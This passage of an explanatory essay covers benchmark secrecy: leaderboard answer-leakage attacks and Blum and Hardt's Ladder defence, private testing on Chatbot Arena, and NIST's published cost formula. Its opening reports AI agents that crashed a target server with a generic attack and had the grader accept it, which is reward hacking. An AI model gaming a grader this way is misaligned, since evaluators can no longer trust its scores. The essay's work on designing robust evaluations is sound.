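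The rate was higher, at least 4.8%, on an internal test in which agents were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw. Some agents instead crashed the target server with a generic attack, and the grading program accepted it. Hiding the answers wouldn't have prevented this. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing such loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and reviewing transcripts.

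Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. ISED advises evaluators to hold back a large proportion of the test set, because developers can use even the released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on the released and hidden questions. If it gets 90% of the released questions right but only 70% of equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably benefited from seeing the released questions or others like them.

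The hidden part has to be large enough for this comparison. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. With so few questions, the comparison would reveal only large differences.

### How a leaderboard leaks its answers

A participant can learn about hidden answers from the scores alone. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions of the kind held on Kaggle. Participants receive the test questions, submit answers as often as the rules allow, and see each submission's score. If every answer is yes or no, the attack goes as follows:

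1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each set that scores above 50% agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. On a leaderboard with 4,000 questions, the final submission would score roughly 54% after 100 random submissions and 61% after 1,000. On new questions it would still score 50%, because the participant has learned nothing about the subject.

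Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants can learn from their scores. When a participant submits new answers, the program compares the new score with their previous best. If the new score is better by a set margin, the program publishes it. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again, so the participant learns only that the new submission wasn't a clear improvement.

Random answers can beat the previous best only a few times, because each success makes the next one harder. This leaves the participant with few useful sets of answers to combine. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it can be ten times larger after 10,000 submissions than after 100. Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the Ladder's error that grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, which is an increase of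 about a quarter over the same range.

An organizer may not know what margin to choose, so a second version of the Ladder sets it automatically, based on how much the new answers differ from those of the previous best submission. If the two submissions differ on 10% of 4,000 questions, the new one has to get about 20 more questions right before its score appears.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 4,000 simulated labels. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Its rankings were close to Kaggle's, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The Ladder therefore gave up little accuracy in a competition where participants had not noticeably exploited the leaderboard.

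The Ladder is weaker if a participant can open several accounts, since each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The Ladder doesn't depend on a secret formula. Participants can know exactly how it works, because the protection comes from withholding scores.

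### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Secrecy can also help developers game a leaderboard if they see results that the public doesn't. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models.

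To see how much this could help, they submitted two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

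More copies would bring a larger gain. If the 20-point margins are ordinary 95% confidence intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their true level on average.

Developers also received the prompts that people wrote when testing their models. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and measured their win rates on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped only to a limited extent on other tasks. A steady supply of new questions therefore doesn't prevent models from adapting to the test if some developers can collect the questions and train on them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena.

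Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and publishing every score permanently. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

An evaluator could follow both this recommendation and the Ladder's by withholding scores that show no clear improvement while a round is open, then publishing every result after the freeze. The Ladder hides most scores from developers as well as the public, whereas Chatbot Arena showed developers scores that the public never saw.

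### What outsiders can do with a published formula

A hidden penalty can reveal a habit that models already have, but developers can't deliberately respond to a rule they don't know about. Evaluators who want developers to build models with more useful confidence therefore have to disclose what the test rewards. A model also needs the rule to decide whether to answer, an argument Kalai and colleagues make for open rubrics.

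A published formula also lets other researchers reproduce results and find mistakes. Using only Oliveira's formula and Flash's published answers, outsiders can show that the published threshold sweep can't be right. The mistake may have been honest, but outsiders couldn't have found it if both the formula and the answers had been secret.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its formulas and weights but hides its test data. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), a model looks at sets of three video frames and answers yes or no to whether they show a public safety event. NIST combines the two possible errors into a cost, then divides it by the lowest cost achievable without looking at the images. With the published weights, the formula is

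cost = share of events missed + 1,980 × share of other sets wrongly flagged.

Lower scores are better. A model that always answers "no" misses every event but never raises a false alarm, so it scores 1, which gives readers a baseline for a degenerate strategy.

The published weights also reveal a possible mistake. NIST weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed event and assumes that only 1% of cases are events, which together make the multiplier 1,980. A model that caught 90% of events and wrongly flagged 5% of the other sets would have a cost of 99.1, far worse than always answering "no". In a system meant to alert emergency dispatchers, a missed event should presumably carry more weight than a false alarm. If NIST swapped the two weights by accident, the multiplier should be about 5, and the same model would have a cost of 0.35.

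Even if NIST intended these weights, developers need to know them to choose when a model should output "yes". The test has 3,000 sets of frames, so with these weights a single false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the cost.

The table compares what three kinds of test disclose before the results are frozen.

| Part of the test | Oliveira's planned round | Kaggle-style competition | NIST's event test |
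|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | public | public | public |
| Thresholds or weights | hidden | public | public |
| Questions | already released | public | hidden |
| Answers | already released | hidden | hidden |

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes the program that includes the event test. Developers submit models to NIST, which runs them on hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to the overview, NIST posts results for all submitted systems, so a developer can't simply keep bad results private. The program is new, and its first results cover only one example model, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

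### Which parts to keep secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for answer keys and unused questions. A model can gain a lot by memorizing them, but if they stay secret, it can't easily prepare for every question an evaluator might ask. Evaluators should also limit the scores that developers see during a round, especially if developers can submit many versions.

Outsiders can't correct errors in a secret answer key. Oliveira's grader rejected two correct answers, and readers know this only because the paper shows both what the model wrote and what the key had. An evaluator can reduce this problem by having independent reviewers check the hidden answers and by publishing questions after retiring them. Combining the answer key with a secret random number and publishing a hash of the result before testing would also let outsiders confirm later that the evaluator hadn't changed the key.

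Keeping the thresholds of a spread penalty secret has almost no benefit. It lowers the score of a developer who games the penalty by at most a third of a point, and it makes the scores harder for everyone else to check. An evaluator who uses such a penalty should publish the formula and thresholds, preferably before collecting any answers, and should also report each model's score without the penalty.
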